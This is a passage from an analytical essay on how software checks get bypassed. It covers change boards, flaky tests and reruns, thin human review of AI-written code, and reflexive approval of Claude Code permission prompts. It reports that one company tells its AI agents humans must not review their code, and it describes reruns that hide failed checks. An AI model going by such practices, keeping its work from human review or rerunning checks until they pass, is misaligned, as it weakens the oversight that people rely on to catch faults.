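The FCA's results support part of this. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had more success, but they also tended to have newer technology and more automation, so release size may not be the cause. Firms that did more of their work with developers and operations staff in one team, as DORA favours, had slightly more failures, though the FCA thought its sample was too small to be sure.

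DORA's advice on approval still relies on the 2019 report. Its newer work focuses on AI. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI lets teams deliver more software, but that the software is often less stable. If this continues, a board that meets for the same two hours will have more changes to review and more faults to find.

### The claim that a board is worse than nothing

Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) based their book *Accelerate* on over 23,000 survey responses from 2014 to 2017. They found that outside approval was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. They went further than the FCA, concluding that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

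*Chapter 7*, a reader's notes on the book, lists the four arrangements compared in the book: outside approval of every change, approval of high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better. Approving only high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance.

"Worse" here refers to speed and recovery. A zero correlation with failed changes doesn't show that boards cause more bad changes to reach customers. Developers and testers may well relax because they rely on a board, but we can't tell from these correlations whether they do.

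They also can't establish causation. Forsgren and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data for a causal analysis. DORA warns that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. If so, boards would be most common at the companies with the most trouble, and boards that prevented some failures could easily show no correlation with the failure rate. The teams that manage without approval may have excellent automated tests, which a struggling company would not gain by abolishing its board.

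The survey may also be too coarse to detect a useful board. The book reports failure rates in bands, and every average in the FCA's review falls within the lowest, 0% to 15%. If respondents answered in the same bands, a board that cut failures from 4% to 2% would not show up in the results. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and social media, targeting people who already knew about modern delivery methods and may be inclined to dislike boards. The programmer Martin Fowler, who wrote one of the book's forewords, admired the research but said he would be more confident in the results once other teams had confirmed them by different methods.

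A separate survey, Forrester's *The New Change Management*, confirms some of these findings. It found no correlation between sending every change to a board and system reliability, business results or failed changes. Effective change management correlated strongly with more reliable systems, although a company whose systems rarely fail may be quick to call its process effective. Forrester also objects to using *Accelerate* as proof that companies need no approval process, because that research compares central approval with local approval.

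There is a good case against sending every change to a board, because the delay is certain and neither survey found a reduction in failures. There is much less evidence about boards that review only the few riskiest changes.

### The change that Swedbank's board never saw

Swedbank is Sweden's largest banking group by number of customers. On 28 April 2022 it changed one of its most critical computer systems to handle new EU sanctions and set the parameters wrongly. The error stopped about 1.7 million deposits, so almost 960,000 customers saw incorrect balances, and many thought money was missing. About 160,000 customers could not make payments. The repair work delayed another 2.1 million payments and doubled some customers' cash deposits. The bank did not fix the last technical errors until 4 May.

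*Remark and administrative fine* (2023), a decision by the Swedish financial regulator Finansinspektionen, describes how Swedbank bypassed nearly every check on the change. The bank's rules required its change advisory board to approve the change because it fell outside the regular maintenance window, but the board never assessed it. Nobody had written a formal change request, assessed the risk or prepared a recovery plan. The system's supplier had earlier expressed uncertainty about the change, and Swedbank did not tell the supplier that it was going ahead.

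A board would probably not have spotted a wrong parameter. It might have asked about the date, since Swedbank's rules required it to consider salary payments, and the bank made the change when most people were receiving their salaries and paying bills. It might also have asked for the missing recovery plan. Swedbank said that ignoring the process had most likely slowed its analysis of the failure and increased the damage. But a recovery plan would have helped whether or not a board had discussed it, so the case is better evidence for preparing changes properly than for holding board meetings.

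Swedbank told the regulator that external auditors and several layers of internal control checked whether staff followed the process. None of them caught this change, possibly because someone who checks whether change requests have the right approvals won't see a change made without a request. Finding such a change requires comparing what has changed in the live system with the list of approved changes.

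Finansinspektionen fined the bank 850 million kronor, or $81.52 million according to Reuters' *Swedbank receives $82 mln administrative fine over lack of IT control* (2023). The maximum was 7.1 billion kronor. The regulator treated the violation as a single event and issued a remark, which is milder than a warning. It objected that the bank had no suitable way of making staff follow the process, but did not examine whether the board found faults well. If staff had followed the process, the bank might have escaped the fine even with a board that approved every change unread. An article on DZone, a website for developers, similarly argues that change management in general collects proof of compliance while fully documented risks pass unnoticed.

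After the incident, Swedbank made annual training on the process compulsory and began building a function into the system to enforce the process. The second measure is more promising because a system that blocks unapproved changes doesn't depend on employees remembering the rules under pressure.

### Peer review, risk levels and logged exceptions

DORA recommends replacing most board approvals with peer review. A colleague reads the change while the team is still working on it and records the approval in the team's software, and automated tests check for faults. This still satisfies separation of duties. It also shortens the wait and gives the decision to somebody who understands the code, although colleagues, like boards, can start approving changes by reflex. DORA would keep the board for coordination and for business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to release sooner.

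Scaling checks to risk also saves time. Under GitLab's *Security Change Management Procedure*, a team handles minor changes internally. Standard changes need a peer review, approval by a manager or the code's owner, and another review afterwards. High-risk changes have a separate category, "comprehensive".

In the FCA's data, major changes were less than 7% of the total, so a firm that fully reviewed only those would skip full review for over 93% of changes. But major changes caused only 2,600 incidents, out of a total that the FCA puts at about 13,800 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. At least 81% of incidents therefore came from changes not labelled major. Those changes still need some check, and there are so many that the check has to be quick and mostly automatic.

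Risk levels also give developers who rate their own changes a reason to understate the risk, because a low rating gets a change through review faster. An understated risk is also harder to notice than a missing approval. DORA suggests analysing changes continuously to flag the risky ones, which would at least provide a second opinion. A company could also have someone reassess a random sample of the low ratings.

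When a change can't wait for approval, a company can keep a logged exception route. The developer makes the change at once, the system records who did it and why, and a colleague reviews it soon afterwards. Whoever handles the system next can then see the bypass. Reviewing a change afterwards works well for a fault that does its damage slowly, such as a security hole that no attacker has found yet. It would have come too late for Swedbank's customers, whose balances were wrong the same evening. For changes that could do damage that quickly, the exception route needs a tested way of undoing them.

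People at the FCA's workshops wanted strict governance and expert review of emergency changes, but the FCA did not measure whether either reduces failures. A log of emergency changes lets a company see how often its staff use the exception route and whether the emergencies were real. If many were ordinary changes that staff wanted to make quickly, the normal route is probably too slow. DORA advises making the normal route fast and reliable enough for emergencies too, which would leave developers little reason to call an ordinary change an emergency.

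## Automated tests and code scanners that developers ignore

Automated checks can review every change within minutes, which avoids the long wait for a board meeting. Developers still ignore them if the results arrive at a bad moment or are usually false alarms.

Most software companies check their code with both automated tests and code scanners. A test runs part of the program and compares the result with the right answer. For example, it might put two items in a shopping basket and check the total. A continuous integration system runs the tests whenever a developer submits a change, and shows green if they all pass and red if any fails. Code scanners, also called static analysers, look for faults in code without running it. A scanner might follow a value through several files and warn that the program will crash if the value is missing. Scanners can find faults that nobody wrote a test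 for, but some of their warnings concern situations that never occur in practice.

### The same analyser, delivered in two ways

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes what happened when Facebook changed how it delivered warnings from Infer, its static analyser. At first, Infer ran once a night on all the code of Facebook's Android app. The Infer team went through the list of warnings and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team thought fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms, but developers fixed almost none of the issues. The team then made Infer post its warnings as comments on each new change during code review. Developers fixed over 70% of these, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same.

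Facebook's developers said that a warning about old code interrupts whatever they are working on, whereas during a code review they are already thinking about the code they changed. They also said that the right person to fix an old fault is hard to find, since whoever caused it may have left the company. A comment on a new change usually reaches the person responsible.

In the skipping rule, c was much higher for the nightly list than for review comments. Suppose a fix takes 10 minutes when the developer has the code in mind, but 60 when they have to get back into old code and then return to the task they interrupted. If fixing a typical fault saves the developer 30 minutes of later trouble, it makes sense to act on the review comment and ignore the list. Scans need to be fast for the same reason. Infer takes about 15 minutes on average to analyse a change, but can take over an hour to analyse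 a whole app, and by then the review may be over.

The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the team assigned very few issues from the list, and the list covered old code while the comments covered only problems that the new change introduced. Faults that remain in old code have already survived testing, review and use, so they may matter less. In a survey at Google, developers considered 74% of the issues they saw while building a program to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase. This difference in importance probably explains some of the gap between Infer's two fix rates. An early warning is still more useful, because it takes less work to act on and is more likely to matter.

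Lists of warnings can work for people whose job is to read them. Facebook's security engineers review the warnings that another analyser, Zoncolan, produces for the whole codebase. In six months, these reviews led to fixes for 122 severe security issues in existing code, while Zoncolan's checks on new changes prevented 211.

### Google's limit on false alarms

Google had already tried putting warnings into code review, and failed. Sadowski and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, describe three attempts to introduce FindBugs, an analyser for the Java programming language:

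1. In 2006, FindBugs began to run every night on Google's whole codebase and list its findings on a dashboard. Few developers visited it.
2. The team then picked out the important warnings by hand and filed bug reports. During a special week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%.
3. Finally, FindBugs posted comments during code review. Google gave this up in 2011 when it replaced its review tool. Developers had lost confidence because of false alarms, and personal settings meant that colleagues saw different warnings.

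Good timing is therefore not enough if developers don't trust the warnings. Google judges its later tools by a stricter measure, the effective false positive, which is any issue that developers see but take no positive action on. This includes correct warnings that developers don't understand and don't act on, but not incorrect warnings that lead them to make the code more readable. By this definition, nearly 100% of the issues that Facebook assigned from Infer's nightly list were effective false positives, even if over 80% of them were real.

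Google allows up to 10% effective false positives for checks that comment during code review. It allows none for checks in the compiler, the program that turns code into a form a computer can run, because a false alarm there would stop a developer from building correct code. The team fixes every existing instance of a problem before switching on a compiler check for it.

Each analyser comment in code review has a "Please fix" button and a "Not useful" button. If an analyser's ratio of "Not useful" clicks goes above 10%, the team disables it until its author improves it. Sometimes a clearer message is enough. Developers complained about one check about once a week because they thought it was wrong. It was right every time, and the complaints stopped when the team reworded the warning.

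Sadowski chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, and the click counts leave out developers who ignore a comment without pressing either button. A strict limit can also exclude useful checks. Facebook's developers fixed only about half the warnings from an Infer check for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and at least one changes it. That is far outside Google's limit, but data races are hard to debug, and the developers made over 2,500 fixes in a year and said they appreciated the reports. It makes sense to tolerate more false alarms when the fault would do more damage, as Facebook does for security.

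### How much a red result means

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code. The result may depend on which of two operations finishes first, or on a network connection. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reports that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. In a later post, Google reported that about 63,000 tests, less than 2% of the total, had a flaky run in a given week.

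Small rates add up because a project has many tests. An average Google project had about 1,000, all of which had to pass before a release, so Micco expected about 15 to fail because of flakiness. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2025) found that many flaky tests fail in clusters with a shared cause, so some runs will have many failures and others none. If the failures were independent, almost every run of the full set would have at least one. Fixing a shared cause can repair many tests at once.

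We can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely a red result is to signal a real fault:

P(fault | red) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a)

Here p is the share of changes that are faulty, d is the share of those that turn the tests red, and a is the share of sound changes that turn them red by chance. Suppose 1% of changes are faulty, the tests catch 80% of these, and 5% of sound changes turn red. Of 1,000 changes, 10 are faulty and produce 8 red results. The other 990 produce about 50. A red result therefore signals a real fault only 14% of the time. The table shows how this changes with the two rates, if the tests still catch 80% of faulty changes:

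| Faulty changes | 5% of sound changes turn red | 1% turn red | 0.1% turn red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 7% | 44% |

By producing fewer faults, careful developers thus make their own tests less believable.

Google's experience looks similar to the 14% case. When a test that had been passing began to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) takes this to mean that five in six such failures were false alarms. But a flaky test can also fail because of a real fault, and Micco says developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their code had caused it. In a reply to a reader, Google (2016) said it kept no accurate count of how often flaky tests masked real bugs. The proportion of failures that are flaky also varies between workplaces. *Understanding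 and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) cites research in which developers met real and flaky failures about equally often.

### Running the tests again until they pass

Developers usually respond to a failed test by running it again. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) describes a common strategy of repeating the test and accepting the result if one repetition passes.

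Rerunning the tests is reasonable for the developer. In the 14% example, investigating a red result would waste time in six cases out of seven, while a second run takes almost no effort. The second run also helps separate real faults from chance failures. If real faults turn the tests red every time and chance failures are independent, the 8 faulty changes turn red twice, but only about 2.5 of the 990 sound changes do. A second red result therefore raises the chance of a real fault from 14% to 76%.

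But some real faults are intermittent too. Suppose a fault makes a test fail in half of all runs. If the developer runs the test up to three times and accepts any pass, the test will catch the fault only 12.5% of the time. A developer who reruns it until it passes will never catch the fault. Customers then get a program that sometimes fails, and the failures are hard to diagnose.

Rerunning also leaves the flaky test in place. Suppose a flaky test turns red twice a month for each of 50 developers, and each rerun takes 5 minutes of attention. If repairing the test takes 5 hours, the team recovers that time in under three weeks, but the developer who makes the repair needs 30 months. So everyone reruns the test, and as more flaky tests accumulate, a red result becomes even weaker evidence of a fault. If the share of sound changes that turn red rose from 5% to 20%, only 4% of red results would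 signal a real fault, and developers would have even more reason to rerun.

Google lets developers mark a test as flaky, so that it reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco says that this encourages them to ignore flakiness in their own tests. It also delays reports of real failures, since a 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to report one. As an alternative, a Google tool automatically quarantines the worst tests so that they no longer block changes, and files a bug report for developers to fix each one. Real faults can still get through, but the bug report records the gap in testing. *The Art of Managing Flaky Tests at Scale* (2025) describes another option, in which a large engineering organisation introduced incentives for making tests more stable.

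Rerunning a failed check is often a hidden way to bypass it. On GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, the standard data feed returns only the last attempt of each run, so the whole run looks successful if a rerun passes. For *Stuck on Red?* (2026), Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues had to retrieve over 200,000 earlier attempts separately to find the failures that reruns had replaced.

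### Working on while the result is red

Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues analysed 30.9 million runs of automated tasks, including tests, on the main versions of nearly 44,000 GitHub projects over 238 days. One run in ten failed. The median streak of failures lasted about two hours, but the one in five that lasted over a day accounted for 91.7% of the time spent failing. A third of the streaks began without a change to the project, so developers had some reason to suspect a problem elsewhere, such as a network fault.

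In three out of five streaks with more than one failing run, developers added new changes while the task was still failing. Some of these changes were presumably attempts at repair. But *Stuck on Red?* also cites a study of 27 projects by Shirakawa and colleagues, in which changes made while the same test kept failing were rarely bug fixes. These repeated failures occurred in only four of the projects but accounted for 42.9% of all test failures. When a task is already failing, a new fault doesn't change the result, so it may go unnoticed until somebody repairs the old one.

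These figures cover code that developers had already merged, so they don't show how often people merge a change despite a failed test. *Beyond the YAML File* (2026) gives an example from the BOUT-dev project, where a reviewer approved a change that had failed on one operating system and wrote that the failure was unrelated. In another discussion there, somebody offered to remove a check, commenting, "I have not looked at the results in years".

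Overriding a failure can be correct, for example when the failure is real but has nothing to do with the change under review. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) distinguishes these unrelated failures from flaky ones. In general, developers still heed failed checks. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI coding agents, of which developers merged 71%. Most of the merged ones had few or no failed checks, and the rejected ones tended to have more.

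### Green results that prove little

A green result can be wrong too, and developers have much less reason to investigate it. Sometimes the checks never ran properly. In *On the Illusion of Success*, Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025) studied "silent failures", in which the system marks a job as successful although it did not complete all its tasks. More often, the tests run but do not catch the fault, as happened at CrowdStrike.

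Many companies judge their tests by coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests run. Coverage is easy to measure, but a test can run a line without checking what it does. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that copies stored data into a new container and returns the container. The tests run every line of the function, but none of them checks the container's contents, so they would still pass if somebody deleted the line that copies the data.

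Mutation testing finds such gaps by deliberately adding faults to the code. A tool makes a small change, such as deleting a line or replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If all the tests pass, the mutant "survives", and the developer knows of a fault that the tests would miss.

The traditional method would create too many mutants for developers to review, with a median of 820 for each change at Google. If an eighth survived, as happens with the mutants Google actually uses, a developer would have about 100 to consider, at several minutes each. Google therefore mutates only new or altered lines that the tests already run, with at most one mutant per line. It also skips code that developers rarely want to test, such as log messages. These limits reduce the median to 7 per change, and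 the tool shows only some of the survivors during code review.

At first, developers judged 15% of the mutants they saw to be productive, meaning worth writing a test for. Google used their complaints to write rules for leaving out unproductive mutants, and the productive share rose to 89%. However, only about 3% of the mutants shown to developers received explicit feedback, so the true share could be quite different.

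In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues examined 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google to find out whether mutants resemble real faults. Existing tests had covered the code in each case but missed the bug. For 70% of the bugs, mutation testing of the faulty change would have produced a mutant that survived the existing tests but not the test developers later added with the fix. A developer who had seen that mutant might have written the test in time. The 70% figure is an upper estimate of the benefit, because the researchers generated every suitable mutant on the relevant lines, and a developer might have ignored the one that mattered. The researchers also had to run groups of tests over 33 million times, or about 22,000 times per bug, which shows why Google doesn't use every mutant in daily work.

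Developers do seem to act on mutants. The more often Google had shown mutants for a file, the more tests developers wrote when they changed it, and the fewer new mutants survived. Testing did not increase in this way for files where developers saw only coverage figures. Projects chose whether to use mutation testing, so developers on the projects that used it may already have been keener on testing. But developers also added tests during individual reviews.

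The other 30% of the bugs had no matching mutant. Of the 50 the researchers inspected, 23 were faults that no obvious kind of small change to the code would have imitated. Mutation testing can show whether the tests would catch a badly implemented algorithm, but not whether the developer chose the right one.

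## Human review of code written by AI

Companies mostly rely on the colleague who reviews a pull request to judge whether the developer chose the right approach. The reviewer reads the changed lines and considers whether they solve the actual problem, handle unusual inputs and fit the rest of the program, and whether the tests would fail if the change broke. As Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) note in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, review also spreads knowledge of the code. Somebody other than the author can then repair it later.

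To do any of this, the reviewer has to understand the change. AI tools have made writing code much faster, but they haven't sped up reading and understanding it as much.

### Why review time becomes the limit

Suppose a change takes 4 hours to write and 1 hour to review, and each developer in a team works 40 hours a week. If the team reviews everything, each developer can finish 8 changes a week by writing for 32 hours and reviewing for 8. An AI tool then cuts the writing time to 1 hour. The team can now finish 20 changes per developer, but only if everyone spends half the week reviewing colleagues' code. If developers keep writing for 32 hours, they produce 32 changes each and have 15 minutes to review each one. Even if writing took no time at all, proper review would limit the team to 40 changes per developer.

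AI saves the author time writing code but gives the reviewer more to read. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), one developer says it feels unfair when AI saves the author ten minutes and takes the reviewer an hour. Reviewers also have their own work to finish. An interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week, and time spent on a colleague's code doesn't help with that. In the skipping rule, c therefore includes the delay to the reviewer's own work.

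AI also makes it harder to guess p, the chance that a change is bad. Reviewers used to read a reliable colleague's code less closely. They can't safely do this if they don't know how much of the code the colleague wrote or even read. A clear description used to suggest that the author understood the change, but an AI tool can now write one for an author who doesn't understand it.

### A company that doubled its output

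*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of what happens to review. It studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, officially measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, along with logs of their use of AI tools.

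| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI may not have caused all of this, since developers chose when and how much to use the tools. After comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46.

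The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company also began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which amounts to a blanket permission. If the figures for volume and coverage describe the same period, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

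The records don't show how many of the silent approvals were reflexive. The bypass rate for human review by the end was therefore between 32%, if none were, and about 79%, if all were. In the earlier release example, review did net harm once the bypass rate exceeded about 56%, so this company could have been on either side of a similar threshold.

### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it broke something. Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, though it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality because a lenient reviewer merges good and bad changes alike.

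The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have reverted much more of the new code if it had regularly broken the product within days. But it is a weak test of whether review still works. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, and review catches 80% of the faults in changes where the reviewer writes comments and none in the rest. When the share of changes that get reviewer comments falls from 39% to 21%, the share of all changes that are faulty and get through rises from 3.4% to 4.2%. If developers revert one in five of these, the revert rate rises from 0.7% to 0.8%. That rise would be easy to miss, even though a fifth more faults would be reaching customers.

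Counting reverts also misses faults that developers fix with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. In a separate check, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-written change, which is mildly reassuring. None of these measures would reveal an undiscovered security hole or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

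Quality may in fact have held up. AI review may have caught what humans no longer looked for, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much.

### Less review in some places, more in others

Studies of other code repositories also find that many AI-written changes get no review from anyone else. *On Autopilot?*, a 2026 study of open-source projects, found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Duma and colleagues that found no review on many AI-generated pull requests. Where people did take part, they were often steering the AI agent rather than independently checking its code.

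Other measurements suggest that reviewers pay closer attention to AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues also cite Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five coding agents with human developers. It found that pull requests from four of the agents drew more comments on average than those from humans, but that pull requests from all five were merged faster, possibly because the agents had smaller, better-defined tasks.

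These findings are compatible because they come from counting different things. An analysis of review conversations leaves out changes that nobody discussed. If a team examines one AI-written change in five closely and approves the rest without reading them, the conversations will still look thorough.

Something similar happened at the company that doubled its output. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Meanwhile, human review was becoming rarer across all pull requests.

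Reviewers there had too much code of every kind, and don't seem to have singled out AI-written code for less scrutiny. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found similar evidence in repositories from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. AI-written pull requests were less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have come from a few people who submit many changes. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all pull requests, including those without signs of AI use. This could mean that reviewers were paying less attention, or that the code had become wordier.

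### What reviewers say they do

Surveys can reveal motives that the logs don't record, but people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. About 9% of those invited responded, and only a few hundred answered each question about how things had changed since AI.

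The respondents' answers fit the measurements of overload. Keeping up with reviews had become harder, according to 56% of them, and easier, according to 22%. Pull requests were too large more often than before for 60% of respondents and less often for 13%. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. One interviewee said that authors in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

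Many respondents (71%) also reported a shift towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This is sensible if tools catch the small mistakes, but it may leave nobody looking for a subtle error in a single line. Another interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone in. However, respondents reported fewer pull requests with inadequate descriptions than before AI, and no clear change in how often testing was inadequate.

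The survey by Rahman and colleagues suggests that reviewers hold AI-written code to a higher standard. They asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For a change meant to reorganise code without altering what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept it from a human author but only 19.7% from an AI. Respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes for all eight kinds of change in the survey, even documentation updates. The researchers treat these differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation.

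*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports more answers from what appears to be the same survey. If they were unsure about part of a change and had no time to verify it, 43.9% of respondents would block the change if it was written by AI, compared with 19.4% if it was written by a human. 55.2% would most often approve AI-written code only after reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written code.

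These are statements about what people would do, and experiments offer limited support for them. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers to accept or reject revisions to code that carried a human or an AI label. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In an earlier experiment, 37 students accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often. So developers may intend to check AI-written code more closely but fail to when it is long, complicated and one of ten changes awaiting their review.

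*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal et al., 2026) uses a third kind of evidence, practitioners' discussions, to build a theory of cause and effect. Newman and colleagues say research of this kind points to possible effects on workload, the spread of knowledge and how plausible code looks, but they warn that the material can be biased or lack context. Such discussions are useful for finding explanations to test, but can't show how often reviewers skip a check.

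### Moving the work back to the author

Several proposed remedies make the author do more before review. One is to limit the size of pull requests. Half of the respondents in Rahman and colleagues' survey said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written change that was very large and undivided. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, only 18% had used or seen a rule that blocks oversized pull requests, but 11% ranked it among their two most helpful measures, so most people who knew such a rule probably found it helpful. The experiment on complex code also gives some reason to expect that smaller changes would help. But splitting 1,000 lines into ten parts still leaves 1,000 lines to read, and a reviewer who sees only one part may miss a fault in how the parts work together.

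Another remedy is to name a human owner who answers for the change and will maintain it. Rahman and colleagues found that 41.8% of their respondents wanted evidence of such an owner before they started reviewing. Many projects have made human responsibility a formal rule. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects they examined on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI and 74% required human involvement.

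An owner who has to repair the damage has a larger L in the skipping rule, and so more reason to check the code before submitting it. Naming an owner may achieve little by itself, because an author can claim a change without understanding it. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said that authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before AI, and 26% said less often. A reviewer can test ownership by asking the author why the code works as it does, provided the author doesn't just pass the question to the AI.

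Authors can also supply evidence that the change works. Because AI can produce unlimited descriptions and tests, including tests that pass no matter what the code does, the most useful evidence is hard to fake and quick to check. For a bug fix, an author can supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The reviewer still has to confirm that it tests the right thing, but that usually takes less time than working out from the code alone whether the bug is gone. For a change meant to make a program faster, the author can supply a measurement that the reviewer can repeat.

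All three remedies lower c for the reviewer by giving the author more work. This seems fair when AI has saved the author several hours, and the extra work also slows the flow of new changes. The evidence that the remedies work is still mostly opinion. Neither survey measured whether teams that used them released fewer faults.

### AI as a reviewer

Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey rated review by the author or an AI tool, before a colleague reviews the code, as the most helpful remedy. AI can find simple mistakes within minutes, so the author can fix them before a colleague spends time on the change. Among respondents who used AI for review, 78% said it improved the quality of their work and 68% said it made them faster.

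However, people who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up. None of the four measures of use and exposure that Newman and colleagues tested correlated with less difficulty, and people who had personally used AI for review reported slightly more. Overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try AI review, and some interviewees said they had adopted it because they were overloaded, so the correlation doesn't show that it makes the problem worse. But if AI review had solved the problem of volume, we would expect its users to be coping better. Its comments also need checking, which may be one reason its users aren't. Of the respondents, 35% said that AI comments were inaccurate at least half the time, and 54% said that AI missed important issues at least half the time.

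AI review may also make people less careful, as other gates do. In the survey, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that they had not reviewed code well enough themselves after relying on AI. Respondents had found helpful ways to deal with the other severe problems of AI review, such as wordy or inaccurate comments, but not with this one.

Suppose a careful human catches 80% of faults and an AI reviewer catches 50%. If they miss faults independently and the human stays careful, together they catch 90%. If the human relaxes and catches only 60% of the faults that the AI missed, the total falls back to 80%, and the AI has added only speed. If the human stops reading, the total falls to 50%. The real figures may be worse, since the two probably don't miss faults independently. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

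Organisations disagree about whether humans should review all code written by AI. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from the Debian software project and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request. The company StrongDM instead instructs its AI agents that humans must not review the code. Requiring review of everything is safer in principle, but a team with 15 minutes to do an hour's reading will probably approve pull requests without comment.

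He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that humans no longer read. A company that did this could reserve its reviewers' time for the riskiest changes, and its testers would know which code only an AI had reviewed. The company could also measure the AI reviewer's detection rate on seeded faults before letting it approve anything alone.

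## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Code review can stop bad code before customers run it, but an AI coding agent can do harm while it is still working. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. Most commands, such as those that run tests, are harmless, but a single wrong one can delete a database or send a password to a public website.

Claude Code's original safety gate is a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. It shows the user what it is about to do and waits. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or approve it and tell Claude Code not to ask again about similar ones.

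Reading a command takes only seconds, but a long task may need approval for dozens of commands, and the agent does nothing until it gets an answer. A developer who starts an hour's task and goes to lunch may come back to find that the agent stopped at the second command.

Under the skipping rule, developers may do better not to read commands carefully, even without the waiting. Suppose careful reading takes 15 seconds per command, one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and a dangerous one would take the developer 10 hours to put right. If careful reading catches 80% of dangerous commands, it saves the developer an average of 0.0001 × 0.8 × 36,000 seconds, or about 3 seconds per prompt, for 15 seconds of reading. Glancing at each command and studying only the alarming ones would make more sense, but a developer who only glances can easily start approving commands without reading them.

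### A 97% approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve reflexively.

They may well do so, but as with change advisory boards, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove it. A developer who refuses 30 commands out of 1,000 has approved 97%, whether or not those 30 commands include the dangerous ones.

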